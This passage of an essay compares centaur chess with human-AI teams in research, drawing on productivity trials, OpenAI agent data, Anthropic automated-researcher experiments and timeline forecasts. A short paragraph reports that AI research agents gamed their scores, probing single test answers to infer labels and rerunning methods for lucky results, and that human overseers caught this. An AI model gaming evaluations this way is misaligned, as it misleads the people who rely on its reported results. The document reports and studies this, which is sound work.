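The third lesson limits the first. Cowen reported that the top players feared the current or next generation of programs would match them. He also reported that Dagh Nielsen had estimated the teams' lead at 300 Elo points or more a few years earlier, while Nelson Hernandez, who prepared openings for Anson Williams, put it at 100 to 150. Both figures were guesses by people with a stake in the format, but the newer one was much lower.

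Other writers were less guarded. In *Smarter Than You Think* (2013), the journalist Clive Thompson wrote that people and computers together were smarter at chess than either alone. In their writing on automation, Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT also treated freestyle chess as a model for work.

Saghafian and Idan (2024) report in *Effective Generative AI* that Robert Work, deputy secretary of defense under Presidents Obama and Trump, argued for "centaur" weapons systems that would combine AI with human abilities and require human control. Chess results bear on only part of this argument, because a government may want a person to approve the use of force even if the machine would make fewer mistakes alone.

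Kasparov still believed that human-computer teams were better than the best programs long after tournament results had turned against that view. In Conversations with Tyler's *Garry Kasparov on AI, Chess, and the Future of Creativity* (2017), a podcast interview recorded that April, Cowen asked whether a person with several programs was still better than the strongest single program. Kasparov said there was "no doubt about it". When pressed, he said it depended on the operator, and that he would probably back a good one with two or three machines against Rybka Cluster, a version of Rybka running on many computers. But Rybka had not been the top engine for years, so he was comparing the team with an outdated program. In the Ultimate Challenge that spring, centaurs had no measurable lead over unaided engines.

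Saghafian and Idan still expect centaurs to be the main form of AI in many fields, but by "centaur" they mean an algorithm that has learned from human intuition. They attribute much of the success of large language models to this kind of learning, for example from people's ratings of the models' answers. By their definition, a chatbot could be a centaur even when nobody checks its answer, whereas the chess definition would make it a machine playing alone, because the human work came before the game. Cowen similarly wrote that machines embody human-machine collaboration even when they play by themselves. In that sense the collaboration never has to end, but the people who did the training may not be the people whose jobs are at stake.

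### Gwern's four phases

Gwern replied in "Advanced Chess Obituary", a section of his notes. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge dates it to the end of 2015, though he added to it later. He argues that the human-computer team is a phase a technology passes through, and illustrates the phases with arithmetic as well as chess.

| Phase | How good the machine is | Arithmetic | Chess, by Gwern's dates |
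|---|---|---|---|
| Subhuman | Worse than most people who try | Pascal's calculator, which hardly anyone bought | 1951–1977 |
| Human | Better than many people, worse than the best | Mechanical calculators that help clerks | 1977–1997 |
| Superhuman | Better than the best people, but a person can still improve its results | People plan and check long calculations while machines do the sums | From 1997 |
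| Ultrahuman | Nobody can improve its results | Digital computers replace human ones | Estimated start between 2011 and 2020 |

The superhuman phase is the centaur period. It is the best of the four phases for workers because the machine makes each of them far more productive and the work still requires them. During the Second World War, Manhattan Project physicists relied on human "computers" who used calculating machines and did the rest of the procedure themselves. The occupation disappeared once programmable computers could run the whole procedure.

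Large productivity gains are weak evidence that a partnership between people and machines will last. A human computer, employed to do arithmetic, would have produced more each year with an excellent calculator until a machine replaced her. Gwern thinks society still gained, because arithmetic became cheap enough to use for almost anything.

His attempts to date the last phase in chess are much less convincing than the phases themselves, because they extrapolate from only two intervals. The first two phases lasted 26 and 20 years. If the third lasted as long as their average, it would end in 2020, and if each phase were six years shorter than the one before, the third would end in 2011.

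Gwern also extrapolated the trends in playing strength from Regan's ratings for 2008, which put freestyle teams at 3128 and engines at 2963, a gap of 165 points. With teams gaining 8.6 points a year and engines 38, the gap would shrink by 29.4 points a year and close in 5.6 years, around the middle of 2013.

The engines' 38 points a year came from comparing two ratings on different scales, one that Regan calculated from moves and a 2016 rating that Komodo earned from results. Gwern got only 13 points a year using Regan's ratings alone, which would postpone the crossing to about 2045. The teams' trend is no more reliable, since it is based on a rise of 26 points in three years, about the size of the margin of error.

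A third estimate contains a plain mistake. In the 2014 Freestyle Battle, centaurs had scored 54% against engines by the time of a later report, which Gwern converted to a lead of 52 Elo points. The standard formula gives

400 × log₁₀(0.54 / 0.46) = 28

His method puts the end of the lead in late 2016 using 52 points and in early 2015 using 28. Neither date is very reliable, because the method again takes a lead measured from moves and subtracts one measured from results.

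He also cites a 2015 match in which the grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky used the 2008 version of Rybka against Stockfish 5, which was rated 240 points higher. Rybka alone would be expected to score about 0.8 points in four games, and with Naroditsky it scored 0.5, from one draw and three losses. Four games are far too few to show that he made Rybka worse, and he had little experience of advanced chess. Still, a grandmaster's help didn't visibly make up for seven years of engine development.

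### Go went through the phases faster

avturchin (2018), in *Gwern about centaurs*, reposted a Reddit comment in which Gwern said that the centaur era in chess had lasted "barely a decade". In the board game Go, he said, it had lasted a year at best.

Go programs needed about thirty years of research to beat weak amateurs. With a new search method, Monte Carlo tree search, they surpassed strong amateurs over the next decade or so. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a strong professional in 2015 and the former world champion Lee Sedol, 4–1, in March 2016. By January 2017 a later version, Master, had won all 60 of its fast online games against professionals, including world champions. Master beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, that May, and AlphaGo Zero surpassed it within months.

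Gwern's figure of a year assumes that a champion working with AlphaGo could have spotted its "delusions", the positions it badly misjudged. One of these misjudgments caused its only loss to Lee. If a champion could have caught them, a team might have beaten the program until Master arrived, but Gwern cites no match between such a team and AlphaGo alone. Any advantage for the team lasted at most a year, and there may have been none.

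He thought the centaur period in chess would have been shorter if serious research had continued after Deep Blue. That seems likely, given how quickly Go programs improved once a well-funded laboratory worked on them. If so, the length of a centaur period depends partly on how much effort people put into improving the machine.

A reader of avturchin's post objected that nobody should generalise from games with complete information and a limited choice of moves to everything people do. Gwern answered that Cowen and Kasparov had done so when they liked the lesson. This is a fair criticism of the optimists, but it doesn't answer the objection. If games are a poor guide to other work, then their short centaur periods are a poor guide too. In the post's heading, avturchin claims that no useful combination of person and machine will last more than ten years, which goes well beyond the evidence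 from the two games in the comment.

### Many fields, many transitions

Most jobs involve several skills, and machines don't master them all at once. *Cyborg periods*, a 2023 LessWrong post from the ACS research group, therefore considers each field separately. A field starts in a human period, may enter a "cyborg" period (the post's term for a centaur period), and may end in an AI period, when people add nothing or make the work worse.

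*Cyborg periods* gives chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) as examples of the AI period. Its examples of the cyborg period were visual art, programming and trading, along with global supply chains, which had been in that period for decades. The post also allows for fields that jump straight from people to AI and fields that never reach the last stage. One transition can affect another. For example, automated persuasion could make some lines of research unpopular and so change what researchers work on.

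Commenters on the post discussed whether chess had really left its cyborg period, since a person can always copy the engine's move. Gwern addressed this point elsewhere, commenting on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog post *We Are the God of the Gaps (a little poem)* that even a player who only copies can misclick.

Another comment on *Cyborg periods* extends the choice between human help and extra hardware to any paid work where a client must divide a fixed budget between people and AI. Suppose an editor charges $100 and improves a report by two points out of a hundred, while another $100 of computing improves it by three. The editor helps, but the client would do better to spend the $100 on computing.

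So a centaur period can end for the worker even while human-computer teams still beat computers alone. The commenter guessed that this had happened in chess, and that $1 million of extra computing would help a team more than its best human member does. Nobody has run that comparison, but employers will usually care less about whether a team beats a computer alone than about whether the money would be better spent on computing.

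### Results outside chess

In *Average Is Over*, Cowen predicted that human-computer teams would do best in many kinds of work. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024) pooled 370 relevant comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the team. On average, teams did better than people alone but worse than the person or the AI, whichever did better alone, though the results varied widely.

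| Comparisons | Average team advantage, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Person better than AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Choosing among set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating something open-ended | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

Whether the person or the AI was better at the task had the biggest effect on how well the team did. One research group used the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI for several tasks. In sorting images of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. In more than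 95% of the systems they studied, the person made the final decision.

These results fit Gwern's phases in one way but hardly resemble what happened in chess. Chess teams kept their lead over engines for years after engines had passed the best players, whereas the average team in these experiments already lost to the AI when the AI was better than the human alone. By the definition used for chess, there was no centaur period in the typical experiment.

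The participants must be part of the explanation. Freestyle players practised for months, knew their engines' faults and competed for thousands of dollars. Many of the experiments used students or online workers who were new to the system. The average also combines AIs that were slightly better than people with AIs that were far better, so it can't show how large a lead a skilled team could have overcome.

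The results by task are more encouraging for the optimists. About 85% of the comparisons came from tasks that, like choosing a chess move, involve deciding among set options. In open-ended tasks, such as writing or making images, the average team came out ahead. These 34 comparisons were too few to rule out an average gain of zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues think the person can supply the idea in open-ended work while the AI fills in the routine parts.

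*AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers' 2026 study of generative AI, found that the average team's shortfall was no smaller, even though one would expect generative AI to involve much more open-ended work.

Two popular remedies, showing people how confident the AI was and explaining its answers, made no significant difference in the 2024 data. A third, giving each partner the parts of the task it does better, had hardly been tried. In the three experiments that did so, the average team advantage was 0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether these teams had an advantage.

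The method may be slightly unfair to teams. When two partners are about equally good, luck helps decide which of them scores higher in a given experiment, and the team then has to beat the higher score. This is unlikely to explain a shortfall of half a standard deviation. A bigger problem is that the method leaves out work that neither partner can do alone, because an experiment had to report a separate score for each partner to be included.

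### A medical team that beat its algorithm

A study of transplant patients shows that a weaker human partner can still improve the result. Saghafian and colleagues worked with the Mayo Clinic to reduce patients' risk of returning to hospital. Their algorithm did much better than the best human expert, but a model that combined the algorithm with the experts' intuition did better than either.

The experts in this team put their judgement into the model, whereas a centaur player looks at the machine's answer and decides whether to overrule it. Saghafian and Idan say that models of this kind limit how far intuition can move the result. Intuition can still improve the prediction, but a bad hunch therefore does less damage than a bad override does in chess.

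Doctors may also know things about a patient that are not in the records, whereas a chess engine has complete information about the position. Saghafian and Idan cite research that finds intuition most useful when data are incomplete or time is short. According to the same literature, people can trust their intuition only in a stable environment with plenty of reliable feedback. Chess provides the stability and feedback, but no data are missing, so a player can have excellent intuition and still have no information to add to the engine's.

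The transplant result is encouraging, though it comes from researchers who favour the approach. It also doesn't show how long the experts would remain useful. If their advantage came from information missing from the records, better records could remove it.

### Turning chess into a forecasting rule

Suppose people stop helping once the machine is far enough ahead of them. The length of a centaur period is then

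T = G / r

where G is the machine's lead over the best people when the team advantage runs out, and r is the number of points by which that lead grows each year.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) reports that the top engine on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list first passed the best human rating in 2006, at 2902. By July 2020 the top engine was rated 3558, a gain of 656 points in 14 years, or 47 a year. The highest human rating on record is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, from 2014.

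The end of the team advantage is hard to date. By 2013 some experienced players thought people no longer helped in 90-minute games. In 2017 a large tournament showed no team advantage. The Algorithmic Bridge puts the end at 2020, partly because teams and engines were drawing their games by then, although draws can hide an advantage. The table assumes engines improved by a steady 47 points a year from 2006 to 2020, then applies the resulting gap to a machine that gains 50 points a year and to one that gains 500.

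| Assumed end date | Engine's lead over 2882 | Engine's expected score against the best person | Length at 50 points a year | Length at 500 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 348 | 88% | 7 years | 8 months |
| 2017 | 536 | 96% | 11 years | 13 months |
| 2020 | 676 | 98% | 14 years | 16 months |

In chess, machines took about a decade to open the gap at which people stopped helping. They would open the same gap in about a year in a field where they improved ten times as fast. Expected scores allow the rule to be applied in fields without Elo ratings. Suppose judges compared the machine's work with the best person's without knowing which was which. If chess is a guide, people would stop helping once the machine won somewhere between 88% and 98% of the comparisons.

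Testing this rule requires a field other than chess. The chess gap is calculated from the pace and the dates, so dividing it by roughly the same pace just returns the number of years used to calculate it.

Go roughly passes this test. AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee corresponds to a lead of about 240 points, though the margin of error over five games is huge. Ten months later, Master won 60 games in a row, which suggests a lead of more than 500 points, since a player with a smaller lead would probably have lost at least one. The lead therefore reached the range in the table within a year, consistent with Gwern's ceiling. But he inferred that ceiling from the same matches, and the fast games may have made Master look stronger than it was.

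The rule fails for the hotel reviews, where the AI was right 73% of the time and people were right 55% of the time. If this were scored like a chess match, with half a point each when both are right or both are wrong, the AI would get 59%, equivalent to a lead of only about 60 Elo points. The rule predicts that people should still be useful at that gap, but the team was four percentage points less accurate than the AI alone.

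The ZackS result also fails to fit, but in the other direction. In 2005 the best engines were rated more than 1,000 points above either Cramton or Stephen, yet the two won a tournament against other teams and unaided engines. If the best centaurs were never the best players, it seems wrong to measure G from the world's best player. A centaur's success depends on how well the operator finds the machine's mistakes, which neither partner's rating measures.

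The human and engine ratings also come from separate groups of players, so using a different rating list could easily shift G by a hundred points, which equals two years of change at the slower pace.

The pace is probably the hardest part to forecast. In Go, the centaur period was over by 2017, if there was one at all. Someone who had measured the progress of Go programs up to 2014 would have seen decades of slow improvement and predicted a long centaur period.

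## 2025–2026: research by human-AI teams and by AI alone

To judge how far AI research has followed the path of chess, we need to know whether AI working alone beats the best researchers, and whether researchers still improve on what it would do alone. In 2025 and 2026, AI companies and outside testers mostly measured how much faster people work with AI, or how many tasks AI can finish without them. Neither measurement compares a human-AI team with the same AI working alone.

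### Developers with and without AI

The best-known trial of augmentation comes from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude models.

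The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI, but afterwards they thought it had cut their time by 20%.

The tasks with AI were chosen at random, so the slowdown can't come from developers saving AI for the hard ones. The result is narrow, though, because people who know a project that well probably have less to gain from an assistant than almost anyone else. Other people may misjudge their own speed in the same way, which is a good reason to distrust figures based on researchers' own reports of how much AI helps them.

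METR (2025) also tested AI working alone, by giving AI agents (programs that carry out a task in many steps) 18 issues from two of the trial's projects. The projects' maintainers had needed between 20 minutes and four hours for each issue, or 1.3 hours on average. METR graded the agents' code with the original developers' tests and then by hand. The agents often wrote code that worked but needed more cleaning up before a maintainer could have accepted it. So in early 2025, on this kind of programming, AI alone did worse than developers, and developers were slower with AI than without it, which is well short of a centaur period.

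METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and newer tools, but recruitment problems made its results unreliable. METR (2026) reported in February that a growing number of developers had declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If the people who gained most from AI stayed away, the trial would underestimate the gain. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged people from taking part. It thought developers were probably benefiting more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but considered its data very weak evidence of how much more.

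*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, so developers may have had some idea of where it would help. The largest estimated speedup for any one developer was 25%, though the highest of 57 results is bound to include some luck.

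Even a flawless version of either trial would measure only augmentation and leave open whether the developers were contributing anything.

### What OpenAI's agents finish unaided

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often the AI agents its researchers use finish tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Success also varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports 79% success at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

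OpenAI explained its method in an earlier report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), published that September. It used an AI classifier to judge whether each task in the researchers' sessions with agents had succeeded, and it measured difficulty by the estimated time a person would have needed. OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain, and it didn't plot points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. The November estimates presumably come from a similar method.

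Leaving out the uncertain sessions could change the measured success rate a lot. Suppose 30 sessions in 100 have no clear outcome and the agents succeed in 46% of the other 70, or about 32. The true rate would be 32% if all the unclear sessions were failures and 62% if they were all successes. The sample also contains only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, which may be the ones they expected to go well. Neither problem obviously explains a doubling in seven months, unless the kinds of task or the share of unclear sessions changed a great deal.

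It is possible to put the doubling on the same scale as chess by treating each task as an opponent that the agent either beats or loses to. The Elo formula then converts a rise from 23% to 46% into

400 × log₁₀(0.46 / 0.54) − 400 × log₁₀(0.23 / 0.77) = 182 points

in seven months, or about 310 a year. The longer tasks give about 380 a year. Chess engines gained 47 a year between 2006 and 2020. These aren't real Elo ratings, and the set of tasks was changing as researchers gave agents harder work, but the agents do seem to be improving several times faster than engines did. METR's testers see the same direction in public models: Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

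A 46% success rate is low compared with a person's. OpenAI defines the tasks by how long a skilled person would need, so a skilled person should finish most of them. The agents therefore hadn't become more reliable than people by October, and the centaur period for these tasks, in the strict sense used for chess, hadn't begun.

The agents can still be very useful. A researcher would need 300 hours to do 100 tasks of three hours each. If agents finish 46 of them, the remaining 54 take the researcher 162 hours. Assigning and checking the work, at 15 minutes for each of the 100 tasks, adds 25 hours. The total is 187 hours, so the researcher gets through the list 1.6 times as fast. Handing over the tasks saves time as long as assigning and checking take less than about 83 minutes per task.

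In this example the researcher and the agents together do better than either would alone, since the agents would leave 54 tasks undone. But the gain comes from the researcher doing what the agents can't, so it would shrink steadily as the agents' success rate rose, even if the researcher never made a bad override.

According to the September report, over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded in the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI concluded that agents still needed significant human steering, which is probably right, but the figure doesn't show how many of those tasks would have failed without it. Some interventions may have interrupted sessions that were going fine. OpenAI could find out by letting a random sample of sessions continue without the researcher's correction and comparing the results. This would be very close to replaying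 a centaur's game from each point where the human overrode the engine.

Nearly all of this concerns tasks that somebody else has already defined. OpenAI said in September that it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to scale up a system. High-level planning made up very little of the agents' output, but this is weak evidence that agents are bad at planning, because a plan is short compared with a program.

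In some places, researchers had started getting help from agents instead of colleagues. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them and went back to other work.

### Experiments that varied human guidance

Two Anthropic projects from 2026 come closer to testing the advantage of human-AI teams, because they varied how much direction people gave the AI. In both, teams of Claude agents were given a problem in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend.

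In the first, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set the agents to work on training a strong model when the only labels available come from a weaker one. They measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (trained model's score − weak model's score) / (score with correct labels − weak model's score)

If the weak model scores 60% and the strong model would score 80% with correct labels, a method that gets the strong model to 75% has a PGR of 15/20, or 0.75.

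Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 of computing and model use. If both people worked eight hours a day, they put in only 112 hours. At $150 an hour, the rate a later Anthropic study paid its experts, their time would have cost about $17,000, roughly as much as the agents, not counting the people's computing costs. However, the agents were free to invent new methods instead of only tuning existing ones.

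Besides comparing AI with people, Wen and colleagues tested the effect of guidance on two teams of nine agents. They gave each agent in one team its own broad research direction and gave the other team none. The team with directions improved much faster and finished with a higher score. The agents without directions soon settled on a few approaches, such as having the model train on its own answers.

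But in development runs, agents given more detailed instructions, in the form of a fixed sequence of steps, did worse than agents left to organise themselves. The fixed sequence moved agents straight on to full training when they would have done better to test a hunch with a small experiment first. Wen and colleagues call these results preliminary, and the comparison of broad directions rests on one team of each kind, so its result could easily have been luck.

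The second project tested guidance more thoroughly. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had teams of five agents try to train small open models out of ten kinds of misbehaviour, including flattery, deception and obeying malicious instructions. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model than the first project's Opus 4.6. Each team worked for up to 48 hours, and every method got about half an hour of training on one processor.

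For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten problems, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, passing it after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The safety researchers never saw any results and couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts.

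Chen and colleagues then reused the human ideas, starting 30 new runs from one idea each. They told the agents to implement the idea faithfully first, then build on it, and to drop it if something else clearly worked better. Another 30 runs on the same problems started without a human idea. The two groups performed about equally well.

A smaller test, on the problem of malicious requests, checked whether a variety of human ideas would help. Seven teams got no human idea, seven got one idea for all five agents to share, and seven got five ideas, one per agent. The teams without human ideas finished highest on average, though the differences were within the margin of error. Giving each agent a different idea made the early search more varied, but the extra variety was gone after about 20 methods, and all three kinds of team ended up using mostly one family of methods.

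So broad directions helped in the first project, and specific ideas made no difference in the second. There are several possible reasons:

- Opus 4.8 may simply have needed less help than Opus 4.6.
- Every team in the second project began with a survey of published research, which may have supplied what human direction supplied in the first. Removing the survey from one run cut the share of the gap closed from 29.4% to 20.7%.
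- A broad direction leaves an agent free to find its own method, while a specific idea has to be a good one.
- The original difference may have been chance.

Nobody can separate these without running both kinds of guidance on the same problem with the same model.

In both experiments, people gave their advice before the run and then left the agents alone, so neither included a centaur in the strict sense. Chen and colleagues in effect compared an engine that had a human-written opening book with one that didn't. In a centaur team, the person would have watched the run and intervened, perhaps by telling two of the agents to try something else when all five had settled on the same method. The result is decent evidence that an expert's opening idea adds little on problems with a clear score, but much weaker evidence about what an expert could add during the run.

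The comparison is less favorable to people when costs are included. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, against $150 for a researcher. A researcher's idea that took the full eight hours cost up to $1,200, while running five agents for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the processors.

People contributed in ways that the scores don't measure. They chose the problems, built the tests and watched for cheating. In the first project, one way agents cheated was to change their answer to a single test question and infer the correct label from whether the score went up. None of the researchers had foreseen how the agents would cheat. In the second, Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly agents rerunning the same method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. A person who throws out a fraudulent result improves the research but lowers the measured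 score, so judged by score alone, the intervention would count as a bad override.

There are also early signs of how such methods perform outside the laboratory. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best ideas in Anthropic's training process, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. Chen and colleagues had the model Claude Sonnet 5 complete the alignment training of an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5's version scored 65% on an automated behaviour audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full training.

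Anthropic's staff presumably used a good deal of AI in that process, so this is one of the few cases where something like a human-AI team and something like AI alone have worked on the same job. The team won by seven points, but it had far more data and could change the whole training method, while Sonnet 5 could only write training examples. Sonnet 5 had the advantage of working directly towards a high score on the audit. With so many differences, the seven points can't be attributed to human judgement.

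### One proof with guidance and one algorithm without

In mathematics and theoretical computer science, AI has produced results beyond intern level. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, and a computer has checked every step. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

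A month earlier, on 16 October, an internal Claude model found the core algorithm of Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) with no human input. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions, each involving three true-or-false variables, can all be satisfied at once. With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices of values to check, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis was that any method's running time must grow exponentially with n in the worst case. The paper refuted the hypothesis with a method whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n.

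The result without human input came first, and the two cases involved different problems, so they don't show that mathematicians are becoming unnecessary.

The Riemann case has no comparison run of the same model, with the same computing power, but without Alpöge. Claude might have found the proof just as quickly alone, in which case his guidance, however sensible, added nothing to the result, or it might have spent a month on a hopeless approach, in which case his guidance was decisive. His account suggests that he mattered most at the beginning, when choosing the approach, which seems believable because a wrong choice there wastes all the later work. But he can't know what Claude would have done without him, just as the freestyle players couldn't know how their engines would have scored alone.

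AI solved the 3-SAT problem alone, without a comparison run by a human-AI team. A computer scientist working with the same model might have reached the algorithm a week sooner, or might have steered it away from a strange idea that turned out to work. The case proves that AI alone can solve a famous problem, but it doesn't show whether a team would have done better or worse.

The public also hears about successes without hearing about the failures. Suppose AI alone solves 10% of a laboratory's hard problems and human-AI teams solve 20%. If the laboratory tries 50 problems each way, AI alone will solve about five and teams about ten. Teams solve twice as many problems in this example, but someone who reads about one impressive result of each kind would see no difference. OpenAI acknowledged this problem when it described its collection of scientific work with GPT-5 as "curated illustrations"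 and "not a systematic sample".

Running the missing arm now would not help much, because any new model may have seen the published proofs in training. A laboratory would have to start with open problems, randomly assign a human guide to some of them, give every attempt the same budget, and publish the failures. Most attempts at famous problems fail, so it would probably have to use easier ones to get enough successes to compare.

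### When might AI replace researchers?

On a podcast in early 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared software engineering to centaur chess. He pointed out that 15 to 20 years earlier, a person checking an engine's moves could beat an engine or a person playing alone. Briefly's *Anthropic's CEO says we're in the 'centaur phase' of software engineering* quotes him: "We're already in our centaur phase for software." He thought demand for software engineers might even rise during this phase, but that the phase might be very brief. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'*, he expected disruption of entry-level office work within "low single-digit numbers of years".

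Amodei's dates for chess are about right, since they cover the PAL tournaments. It is more doubtful that software was in the same phase, since eight months later OpenAI's agents still failed three-quarters of the time at writing code to serve models. If he meant that engineers with AI get more done than either engineers or AI alone, he was probably right for a lot of software. But then the centaur period of chess is a poor guide to how long the phase will last in software, because AI has yet to surpass the best people at some kinds of software work.

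The most detailed forecasts come from the AI Futures Project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027 unless companies chose to slow down substantially. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

Their main reason was a new estimate from METR, whose *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* appears among METR's recent publications. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7, which is what one gets from 2^0.8. They then extended several trends:

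| What they extended | When it gives a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing research directions and experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Speedup that staff report from using AI | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Speedup gained per point on a general index of AI ability | July or December 2027 |
| The group's full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

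The dates agree quite well, but several of the methods depend on the same METR estimate, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace. At those limits, the same calculation gives 1.2 and 2.4 for AI's contribution. Lifland and colleagues use 1.2 as one estimate for May 2026, so at the low end of METR's range there would have been no acceleration since the spring and little reason to change the forecast.

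The row for reported speedup relies on self-reports, which Lifland and colleagues agree may be too optimistic. The developers in METR's first trial reported a 20% gain when they had lost time. Lifland and colleagues also warn that assuming a steady exponential trend may be too cautious if AI starts to speed up its own development.

The group's forecasts have changed a lot in a year. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his middle estimate for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, barely changed the dates but started to base them on how much AI speeds up engineers. It tracks how long the speedup minus one takes to double. An engineer who works 1.5 times as fast would work twice as fast after one doubling and three times as fast after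 another. The most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that METR's figures implied less than three months later.

That record is a reason to give the 2027 date a wide margin in both directions. Dismissing the date would be a mistake, though, because the group had been surprised by how fast things were going and promptly said so.

In this forecast, a superhuman AI researcher arrives roughly when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Similarly, an automated coder arrives roughly when a company would rather lose its engineers than stop using AI to write code. Both definitions compare AI alone with people alone, and chess reached the equivalent point at the start of the centaur period.

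OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher that works "under human supervision" by March 2028. The company could meet that target while its staff were still improving the results, so the date is not a forecast of when human-AI teams will lose their advantage over AI alone.

A deliberate slowdown could also push all of these dates back, and some of the people building the systems would welcome one. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for voluntary slowing and mandatory safety rules the same weekend the company published its September figures.

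If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, a company in that position would rather lose its researchers than its AI, but it would keep both as long as the researchers improved the work by more than they cost. In centaur chess, human players eventually stopped giving their teams an advantage. The 2027 forecast doesn't give a date for when researchers would stop being worth their cost.

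## Where research differs from chess

Chess players compete at a single task, choosing the next move. Once engines did that better than any team, people had little left to add. Researchers do several kinds of work, and much of it has no agreed score. Some differences between the two fields should keep people useful for longer in research than in chess, but at least one, speed, could end their usefulness sooner.

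### Choosing the question

Chess players know their goal, but researchers have to decide what is worth finding out, and even a good answer has little value if nobody needed it. AI companies seem to have left this decision to people. METR assessed four leading companies and saw no sign that they left research priorities or spending to agents, according to *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026).

That may be caution or habit, since AI can propose and rank research questions too. The best way to judge its proposals is to carry them out. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) describes such a test in research on language processing. Each of 43 experienced researchers was randomly assigned an idea from either another expert or an AI system, without being told which. They spent an average of 103 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper on it. Reviewers, who didn't know the source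 either, scored the papers from 1 to 10. The same ideas had been scored in an earlier study, before anyone tried them.

| Measure | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

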